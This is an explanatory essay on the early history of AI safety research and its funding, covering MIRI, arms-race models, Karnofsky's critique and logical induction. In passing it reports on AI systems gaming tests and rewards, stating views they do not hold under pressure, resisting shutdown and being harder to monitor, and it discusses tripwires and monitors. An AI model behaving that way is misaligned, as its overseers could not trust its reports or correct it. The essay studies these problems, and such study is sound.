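Suppose there are 100 developers, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of following a safety rule. At least 90 will almost certainly follow it, but the chance that all 100 do is only about 37 per cent (0.99^100). A law that most people obey is therefore enough if a rule-breaker can do only limited damage, but not if a single rule-breaker can destroy humanity.

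Yudkowsky thought that people could no more choose between these two situations than they could choose the speed of light. If one AI can suddenly move far ahead, the result depends on whoever builds it. Humans came to dominate the planet in a similar way, by crossing certain thresholds slightly before their relatives. He expected such sharp jumps, so he favoured a local strategy. He also thought it more practical for a small group, because raising $100 million is hard but changing world politics is much harder and takes decades. He did not think developers could solve the problem by limiting their own AIs, because a limited AI helps only if it can stop someone else from building an unlimited one.

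He added that preparing for a sudden rise would do little harm if the rise turned out to be slow, since the same theory could then help make most AIs Friendly. This is a good argument for the theory but a weaker one for the organisation, because a private team that has spent ten years on mathematics cannot quickly become a political movement, and by his own account such movements take decades to build.

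### A small team or an open project?

A small team can keep secrets and act without asking anyone's permission, but its members may all make the same mistake. In *The problem of graceful deference*, a researcher recalls being asked in about 2016 why he worked on decision theory. He gave theoretical reasons, but now wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did. If five people each have a 70 per cent chance of choosing the right research topic and judge independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, they appear to agree completely, but the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

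Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, preferred open development, though they said their reasons were intuitive. They distrusted elite groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. They thought an outside power might seize a secret project, or a member might defect with its results, whereas many more people can look for errors in an open one. They accepted that terrorists could copy the work, but observed that terrorists had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already available, apparently because they lacked the skills.

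They did not think anyone could guarantee a Friendly AI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds:

| Suggestion | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Give the AI several kinds of ethical knowledge | It would compare cases, reason from principles, form good habits and respond to other people's feelings |
| Teach it in stages | It would learn to share with others before studying abstract justice |
| Give it stable goals arranged in a hierarchy | It would derive smaller goals from a few top ones and keep improving its understanding of those |
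| Keep early self-improvement slow | It would want to consult people and other AIs before changing itself |
| Connect it closely to people and the internet | Many people would train it, and online sources would show what they value |
| Help people with opposed views to reach agreement | They would explore possible futures together, as negotiators did in South Africa at the end of apartheid |
| Create a community of AIs | If one AI began to behave badly, others with similar ethics would correct it |
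| Develop software and ethical theory together | Researchers would revise their ideas at each stage of progress |
| Build advanced AI sooner | Slower computers would give the theory more time to keep up |

Goertzel and Pitt admitted that a community of AIs would give no protection if one member suddenly became far more powerful than the others. The community would also work best if the AIs could read each other's thoughts, which is easier when those thoughts are explicit logical statements than in the kind of system most researchers expected to succeed.

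The last suggestion assumes that computers will get faster at much the same rate whatever AI researchers do. If so, it is safer to develop the ideas while hardware is still slow. But successful AI attracts money for more hardware, as the large data centres of the 2020s show, so starting early can make powerful computers available sooner and remove the extra time it was meant to provide.

Open development is also less useful for checking a neural network than for checking ordinary software. Outsiders can read the code that trains the network and still not know what goals it has learned. They can learn more by experimenting with a released model, but its developers can't take it back if someone finds a serious fault. People also can't rely on terrorists' lack of skill to prevent misuse if the AI supplies that skill.

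### Universities and governments

The Singularity Institute hoped to bring academics into the work while keeping its own team. With another $500,000 a year, it planned to offer prizes for solving important problems, invite professors to spend sabbaticals with its researchers, and run a two-week summer programme for talented mathematics and computing students. Shane Legg suggested funding several research teams, as venture capitalists fund companies, and dropping those that made little progress. This would test more than one approach, but it would require a way to recognise progress in safety before a dangerous machine existed.

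The legal scholar John McGinnis wanted the government to pay for safe AI research instead of regulating the field. The judge Richard Posner went further and proposed a federal board that could forbid research projects that pose an undue risk to human survival, though it would have no power over projects outside the United States.

Goertzel and Pitt thought governments were unlikely to stop general AI at any stage. At first, nobody would be able to distinguish it clearly from useful software. They could not imagine the United States forcing search engines back to 1997 technology or limiting the intelligence of video-game characters. Later, they expected an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that human-level AI was close. Some countries might then ban it, but others would speed up. A ban that many ignored could be worse than none, because it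 would leave the work to the people who cared least about safety.

Their forecast has been fairly accurate. After ChatGPT made general AI look much closer, investment rose and no major government banned its development. Their objection about definitions is weaker now, because a law can limit the computing power used in training without defining intelligence. However, progress in software makes such a limit less reliable.

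### Training people to reason and forecast

The Singularity Institute also spent much of its time on work that was not about AI. It taught "rationality", meaning methods from probability theory, decision theory and psychology for forming accurate beliefs and acting on them. Its website Less Wrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month in 2011, and the Institute called the community around it a critical source of money and talent. The Institute ran two training camps that year but wanted a separate organisation to take over the teaching so it could concentrate on Friendly AI. The Center for Applied Rationality began taking over the teaching in 2012.

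Some of this probably helped the research. Discussions on Less Wrong contributed to the decision theories of Yudkowsky and Wei Dai. The Institute also credited the Singularity Summit with bringing in speakers who later produced relevant work, including Omohundro. But his talk at the 2007 Summit was already about self-improving AI, so the conference may have publicised his work more than prompted it.

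The best evidence that such training improves judgement comes from a forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence services. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning made forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than an untrained group's. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. If someone gives a 70 per cent chance to an event that occurs, the squared error is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. A 10 per cent improvement would reduce an average error of 0.20 to 0.18.

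This is a useful gain for such a short course, but the questions were about political events that people could usually check within a year. Forecasters of advanced AI may wait decades to learn whether they were right, so they get little practice. The dates Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky gave for superintelligence either were years or decades too early or will soon pass, and an hour's training probably would not have corrected them.

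### Should the results be secret?

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, wrote that much of the Institute's technical agenda should stay secret, for the same reasons one might hide the DNA of a synthetic "supervirus". He thought it safe to publish some problems so that other researchers could help:

- extending Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones, including to agents that are part of the world they predict;
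- working out people's utility functions from realistic models of how they make decisions;
- defining exactly what it means to extrapolate someone's values;
- modelling the economics of self-improving systems.

Even this list was controversial. One commenter argued that nobody yet knew how to make a machine maximise something in the real world instead of a mathematical quantity, and that finding a way would be a step towards the disaster the Institute feared. By this reasoning, the Institute was proposing to publish one of the more dangerous parts of the research. Another commenter was uncomfortable with the secrecy, and someone later asked whether donors could support an organisation that censored less.

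Secrecy protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery. If a careless developer would find a method two years later anyway, hiding it delays that developer by two years at most. During that time, outside safety researchers cannot use the method or find its faults. Public discussion had already helped find a fault when a commenter corrected Muehlhauser's account of the five-and-ten problem. MIRI nevertheless became more secretive and in 2018 made non-disclosure its default for new research.

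Wei Dai raised a more basic objection in the online discussion of the Institute's 2011 workshop, and it also applied to secret work that might leak. He said he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. Within Friendly AI research, only ethics and the study of how philosophy makes progress looked safe to him, and he did not think more money would speed up either one much.

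One participant praised his caution, since it might be impossible to build general AI without first solving problems such as self-reference. But the same participant thought some lines of decision theory might help Friendly AI more. Another replied that decision theory is inseparable from the theory of Friendly AI because it clarifies what beliefs and preferences are, and that if everyone stopped developing that theory, "we lose automatically".

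That reply shows why not everyone should stop, but Dai was deciding only for himself. If his work helped both sides equally, someone else's work on ethics could still improve the odds while he stayed out. Developers built today's leading systems without these decision theories, so the work did little of the harm Dai feared, but it has not yet made those systems safer either.

### Does safety research speed up AI?

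The clearest case of spillover came from a different line of safety research. Christiano and others developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method made models better at following instructions and much more useful as products, so it brought forward both the date when safety research would be ready and the date when capability research would be ready.

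In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested dozens of language models on standard measures of ability and combined the results into one capability score for each model. They then compared that score with the models' results on tests that researchers use to measure safety. Many of the safety results closely followed capability, including those from a popular test of truthfulness. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no new safety work and still report progress on safety. Other safety results were only weakly related to capability or got worse as capability rose. More capable models, for example, knew more that could help someone make weapons.

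*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tried to measure honesty separately from knowledge. The researchers asked models what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer models are harder to monitor, which is a case of capability making safety worse.

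So at least some safety problems remain as models become more capable, and someone who shares Dai's worry would do better to work on these. But none of these studies measures how much a given safety project speeds up capability research. A test may be unrelated to capability even though the method that improves its score also helps to build stronger models. Researchers still have to judge this effect separately for each project, mostly without data.

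### Shulman's case for arms control

Choosing research topics carefully does not help much if governments or companies are racing to build advanced AI. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, considered the common objection that regulation would fail because countries compete, as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had sometimes failed. He examined how far this comparison holds. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the argument and concluded that countries would gain more from controlling AI than nuclear weapons, but would find it harder.

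One reason for the larger gain is that the leader in an AI race might win everything. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Spying on the American project helped the Soviet Union, and taking part in it helped Britain. If an intelligence explosion made research 100 times faster, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. The leading country might then be able to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. Shulman and Armstrong worried less about drones and other military uses of AI, because a country slightly behind in these can still defend itself with older weapons.

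The risk of accidents is another reason to avoid a race. Scientists on the Manhattan Project checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found it extremely improbable, so history offers little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon if the risk were substantial. An AI accident could kill everyone, while the country that developed the technology first would keep most of the benefit. Each country therefore has an incentive to take more risk than is good for the world. For instance, a country could give its AIs more computing power, which would let them work faster but make it impossible for people to supervise them in detail.

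It would be hard to check that countries were complying with a ban. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, but Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to watch both throughout every country that signed. Other countries can punish a nuclear violation afterwards, whereas a government that secretly started an intelligence explosion might soon be too strong to punish. Because a ban would also give up AI's benefits, they preferred agreements that let countries develop AI more slowly and safely and share the results.

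They also suggested that early AI systems might help, though they acknowledged a risk of permanent dictatorship. If these systems gave some countries a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those countries could enforce safety rules on everyone and take the later steps slowly. The same power could also support a dictatorship, which is much the same weakness as in Goertzel's AI Nanny.

The specialised chips that training now requires make verification easier than Shulman and Armstrong expected, and past arms control offers a lot of experience to draw on. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews how countries have monitored agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. An analysis in War on the Rocks lists what negotiators of an AI agreement would have to settle: what inspectors must see,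 who must reveal it, what other secrets this would expose, and whether inspectors would detect a violation soon enough. It also warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Shulman and Armstrong argued that this interest exists, but inspections are useful only if governments believe it does.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a simple mathematical model. It has five rules:

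1. Each of *n* teams has a level of skill *c*, drawn at random from anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' precautions make no difference.
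5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

The number *e* measures enmity between teams. At 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

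*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If each team knows only its own skill, weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the next team. The results are as follows, with safety never going above 1:

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster when µ is low | Chance of disaster when µ is high |
|---|---|---|---|
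| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Their own skill | *c*/*K*, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1 | 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)*K*), if µ < *K* | *K*^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) |
| Everyone's skill | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*) |

### Two teams, with numbers

Take µ = 1 and two teams, A with a skill of 0.9 and B with 0.6. Team A wins in every case, but its precautions vary:

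| What teams know | A's safety, *e* = 1 | A's safety, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Their own skill | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Everyone's skill | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In the public case, a lead of 0.3 allows A to choose a safety level of up to 0.6 without giving B a reason to compete. To overtake A, B would have to reduce its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 30 per cent chance of success. If B lets A win, there is a 60 per cent chance of a safe AI. B values that outcome at half as much as a safe AI of its own, so letting A win is worth 0.3 to B, slightly more than competing.

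Other pairs of teams would be closer together or less skilled. The average chances of disaster over all possible draws are:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill µ | Nothing known | Own skill known | All skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

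Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and importance of skill µ = 4, the risk falls slightly from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

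Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. More knowledge does not always increase the danger, although the paper's summary says it does. In the second row of the table, the risk is lower when all skills are public than when each team knows only its own.

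### How far can the model be trusted?

Nobody has measured µ or *e*, so the percentages are not estimates of the real risk. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, so it fits best if a sudden takeoff makes one launch decisive.

Another assumption is that a given level of safety always slows a team by the same amount. If researchers halved this slowdown, each team's score would become *c* − *s*/2. This has the same effect on the race as doubling µ, and for two bitter rivals who know at least their own skill, it reduces the risk from 67 per cent to between 33 and 42 per cent. Safety methods that take less time can therefore make a race less dangerous even if nobody agrees to slow down. For some products, safety may not slow development, as when training from human feedback made models more useful to customers.

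The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas real teams have to guess. Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or reckless teams to take the lead. Suppose an AI is too dangerous to launch and each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. This is a reason to want fewer teams even if the teams are not hostile to each other.

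Goodwill alone may not be enough either. When two teams know only their own skill and µ is 1, the formula gives a risk of about one-third even as enmity approaches zero. A team that becomes more careful may lose to one that is less careful, so neither has a reason to become more careful first. If enmity is exactly zero, it is also an equilibrium for both teams to be completely safe, but each has to trust the other to choose it.

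Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams, agreeing on common aims, and steering research towards kinds of AI where cutting precautions brings little advantage. They argue that in some situations teams would do better to hide what they know about their own abilities, but accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust. The essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* adds that talking too openly about an arms race could speed one up. This is a real drawback, but governments can hardly negotiate about a danger without discussing it.

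### Competition and rules in late 2026

According to the same essay, there was a decent chance that governments would build general AI first. As of December 2026, private companies lead instead, and no treaty limits the capability of the systems they may train. Existing rules are mostly majoritarian. In 2025, for example, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which is close to the example Yudkowsky gave in 2008. The law could make most companies more careful, but it would not stop a developer in another country.

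Competition between AI companies now resembles the model's public-information case more than its safer no-information case. Benchmarks rank the leading AI systems within days of their release, and METR has published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Outsiders need such information to judge the danger and to check any agreement to slow down. But companies can also use it to see how close their rivals are, and in the model a narrow lead makes the leader cut its precautions.

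## Was the research worth funding, and what did it produce?

Early research on AI safety depended almost entirely on private donors, who had to judge work that few people were qualified to assess. GiveWell, which mostly evaluated international aid, received repeated requests to look at the Singularity Institute. In May 2012 Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained why it would not recommend donating to the institute.

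### Karnofsky's objections

One of Karnofsky's three main objections was that the Institute had ignored Tool AI. The other two concerned the theory of Friendliness itself.

Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if the Institute designed a superintelligence, produced a formal argument that it was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the argument. The proof might contain a mistake or define safety wrongly, or the machine might have a faulty model of the world. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find such mistakes after decades of practice with security proofs. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, and nobody could run a trial of this one first.

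Karnofsky also saw a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant. Programmers judged Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was, so good behaviour might be part of what makes a program intelligent. Together, his two figures give a less than 1 per cent chance that the theory would be relevant and work.

Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. By this reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people is worth 8,000 lives. He thought the argument was invalid and noted that the Institute's leading figures, including Yudkowsky, did not accept it either.

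Karnofsky was equally critical of the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and published little. Its staff seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people, but he saw no achievements to show this. They spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of on AI or the theory of Friendliness. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the Institute, equal to 22 per cent of that year's budget. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the Institute's mission than giving it. He still considered the reduction of extinction risks a promising cause, and suggested that committed donors save their money for a better organisation.

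### What the Institute said and changed

After reading a draft of the review, Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong for reasons the Institute had never explained clearly. In a comment on the review, he added that the Institute was already making comprehensive changes.

He and Yudkowsky replied that the objection to Friendly AI depended on the objection about tools, because the danger of launching a Friendly AI is a reason to choose another design only if a safer one exists. They added that comparing such designs was part of a Friendly AI researcher's job. This answers the charge that the Institute had committed itself to one kind of machine, but it does not provide the experiments whose absence worried Karnofsky.

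In early 2013 the Institute, by then called MIRI, decided to spend less on outreach and more on mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* reports that by October staff were running small pilot projects to find out which kinds of outreach and research worked. Paul Christiano was developing a theory of probability for mathematical statements, which had come out of a workshop in November 2012. MIRI's activities now matched its stated goal much better, although its mathematicians still had no machine on which to test their results.

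Karnofsky later changed his mind more about the importance of AI risk than about the value of the research. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell, and had made AI risk one of its priorities. His forecast that Friendliness would become irrelevant was partly right. Training models to be helpful did make them both more useful and better behaved, but models that knowingly game their tests show that a capable model can still lack good goals.

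### Was the work premature?

Karnofsky had raised the question of timing a year before the review, in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the Institute. In the transcript GiveWell published, Tallinn hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He admitted that their value was hard to assess because nobody knew how soon anyone would need them. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his concern, and compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

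In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng similarly likened fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell's reply is a good answer to anyone who would ignore the problem of controlling AI while trying to build it. It is less useful for deciding what to research, because the colonists know they will need oxygen, whereas researchers in 2011 did not know what kind of AI they would have to control.

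The best defence of such early work is that it identified problems and trained people, even where its solutions did not last. Tripwires are a fair example. In 2011, Tallinn could anticipate the need for a monitor, but not what it would read. AI companies now monitor their agents and can stop them, but engineers designed these monitors around language models, which write out commands and often their reasoning.

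### Did it draw attention from present harms?

A different complaint is that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harm that existing systems do. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on an influential paper about language models made this argument against an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

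This objection has little force as a criticism of early donor spending, since the Singularity Institute's whole budget in 2009 was about $541,000. It had become more serious by 2023, because AI risk was then competing for the time of ministers and legislators.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about catastrophic risks from AI distracts people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In their survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, participants who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry, but it does not show how legislators divide their time or how companies divide their budgets.

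The two kinds of work also overlap. A method for finding out what a model has learned can help an auditor check it for bias and a researcher check it for deception. But a theory of self-modifying agents doesn't help anyone compensate workers or protect privacy, so the overlap was small for the research that MIRI prioritized.

### How the subject reached computer science

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* collected arguments that the early advocates had scattered across blogs, mailing lists and conference papers. It became a bestseller, and Elon Musk recommended it publicly. Neural networks were improving quickly when it came out, which made the subject seem less remote.

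In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and people concerned about long-term risk together in Puerto Rico, and afterwards published an open letter. Thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and came with a list of priorities by Russell, Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark. For computer scientists, they divided the work into four parts:

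- **Verification:** did we build the system right?
- **Validity:** did we build the right system?
- **Security:** can we stop outsiders from manipulating it?
- **Control:** if we built it wrong, can we still fix it?

Each part has a short-term version for systems such as self-driving cars and a long-term version for much more capable machines. The long-term problems include several of MIRI's, such as verifying a program that modifies itself and building a machine that does not resist being switched off.

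| Topic | Lists of 2010–12 | Priorities of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable goals in a self-modifying machine | At or near the centre | One long-term problem among many |
| What a machine should value | A major group of questions | Part of validity and of machine ethics |
| Correcting a machine after launch | Mostly a matter of confinement | One of four main parts |
| Brain emulation | A programme, or questions under other headings | No programme |
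| Jobs, privacy, legal liability, autonomous weapons | No programme | A large part of the short-term work |
| Recruitment and fundraising | Prominent in the 2011 plan | Outside the list |

Readers had to accept much less to support the new list. A computer scientist could agree with every item without believing in an intelligence explosion, because work on verification or security would be useful anyway. This broadened the coalition, but it also meant that someone could support the priorities while doing nothing about superintelligence.

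Musk gave $10 million for a research programme. After review, the first round had more good proposals than it could fund, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the programme awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, an average of about $190,000.

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano and two colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated some of the old worries as machine learning experiments. In one example, a cleaning robot is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it could earn the reward by closing its eyes instead of cleaning. A student could build a small version of such a problem and measure progress on it, something Karnofsky had found missing from the Institute's theory.

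### Logical induction

MIRI continued to work on theory. It had identified three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues an objective, making the design tolerate human error, and choosing the objective. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, MIRI concentrated on the first because it offered the most questions researchers could work on at the time. That is a sensible way to organise a small team, though the most tractable challenge may not be the most important.

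The best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. It addresses the problem of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove. Their answer uses an imaginary market:

1. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
2. Every day the reasoner announces a price for each share it has considered. The price is its probability for the statement.
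3. A separate program gradually publishes proofs.
4. Traders buy and sell at the announced prices. Each trader is a computer program that has to finish its calculations within a reasonable time.

A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares. Because many statements remain unproved, the published proofs still allow several ways of labelling statements true or false, and the shares could have a different value under each. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth never falls below some fixed level but can rise without limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader of the permitted kind can exploit its prices.

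This one condition requires a great deal. Suppose the reasoner prices "the trillionth digit of pi is odd" at 60 cents and "the trillionth digit of pi is not odd" at 55 cents. A trader sells one share of each, for $1.15 in total. Exactly one statement is true, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps 15 cents whatever the digit is. If the reasoner kept making mistakes of this size, the trader's profit would grow without limit, which the condition forbids. The prices of a statement and its negation must therefore eventually approach a total of $1.

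The condition also makes the reasoner learn patterns before it can prove them. If about half the digits are odd but the reasoner keeps pricing the claim that a digit is odd at 40 cents, a trader who buys these shares gains an average of about 10 cents on each, or about $100 after 1,000 digits. To avoid losing money without limit, the reasoner has to move its prices towards 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to compute such prices. Their method lists all the permitted traders, limits how much each can lose, gives later traders on the list less and less weight, and combines them into one. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. If that trader's demand for a share is 3 − 5*p* at price *p*, for example, the right price is 60 cents, where demand is zero.

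The search works only because the traders' orders must change smoothly with prices. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would leave no price at which demand is zero. The same restriction lets the reasoner handle statements about its own prices, which would otherwise lead to paradoxes.

A logical inductor also learns to treat its own future prices as reliable, since they will incorporate more proofs. This partly answers the old problem of trusting a better-informed successor, but it covers only beliefs, not goals or actions. The guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on interesting problems.

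### Functional decision theory

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory. An agent following the theory chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best results, taking into account every place where someone runs or predicts that procedure.

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how functional decision theory differs from the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 afterwards, which she can tell almost perfectly from his face. Once he is in town, paying neither causes his rescue nor gives him new evidence of it, so both standard theories tell him to keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves him behind. A man who follows functional decision theory would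 pay, so she rescues him. If he values his life at $1 million, he ends up $999,000 better off than if she had left him.

The theory still lacks a general account of what would follow if a mathematical function gave a different answer, and this gap underlies the five-and-ten problem. Also, few developers think they have the problem that the theory solves.

### What outside reviewers found

In 2016 Open Philanthropy attempted the most thorough outside assessment of this research. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff. Four technical advisers (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano) did the internal reviews, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student did the external ones.

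| Result | Reviews | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| A program that reasons about its own proof system | Two advisers, one outsider | Technically impressive |
| Optimal predictors | Two advisers, two outsiders | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | Two advisers, two outsiders | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Learning when feedback is delayed | Two advisers, two outsiders | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
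| Logical induction, not yet written up | Christiano and Dewey, after a presentation | MIRI considered it stronger than its older work |

Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research should make AI safer. The reviewers and grant staff then met for a day. According to one summary of their view, the five results together were comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

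MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. If so, their reaction is weak evidence of the quality of the work. But anyone could defend bad research the same way, and donors still had no good way to check the work, a problem Karnofsky had described in 2012.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave the money mainly because MIRI had written about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did, had helped several other researchers and organisations get started, and brought an unusual point of view to a small field. The five results had little influence on the decision to give. However, Open Philanthropy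 thought that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave much more, $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a single very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical. If experts are rarely impressed by work of this kind, a very positive review deserves attention, but a funder that consults enough experts will eventually find one who likes almost any project. Open Philanthropy concluded only that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

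### Dewey's doubts

In 2017, Dewey estimated that if researchers did little other alignment work, MIRI's theory of reliable agents, once mature, would have about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he expected other work to succeed without the theory.

He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an ideal reasoner had helped anyone repair or design a real AI system. If such theories were going to help with advanced machines, he expected to see some sign that they helped with current ones. Few AI researchers had become enthusiastic about the programme, although several had taken up other problems that MIRI raised. He was more hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

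Soares replied that the aim was not bug-free code. He worried about design choices that look small but are very hard to undo. He compared them to an early 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security faults. Basic theory might help designers recognise such choices in time.

Dewey nevertheless wanted MIRI to continue at about its existing size, because hardly anyone else would fund the work and a 10 per cent chance was worth some money. A comment under *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a similar argument, that a field should support research based on unusual assumptions because other groups are not testing them. This reasoning justifies funding a small programme but not making it the field's first priority.

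Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, later found that supporters had defended the programme in four partly conflicting ways. Supporters variously argued that it might produce useful by-products, clear up confused ideas, specify an ideal that engineers could approximate, or predict how advanced agents behave. This disagreement helps explain why assessors found the research so hard to judge. Logical induction, for instance, does well at clearing up confusion but poorly as an ideal for engineers to approximate.

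### MIRI's own verdicts

When Dewey assessed MIRI's research programme, MIRI had already begun to supplement it. In 2017, MIRI's leaders became more worried that advanced AI might arrive soon, and they started engineering-heavy research that they mostly kept private. They hoped to find a new foundation for AI that people could understand and align, and that didn't rely on gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's weights during training.

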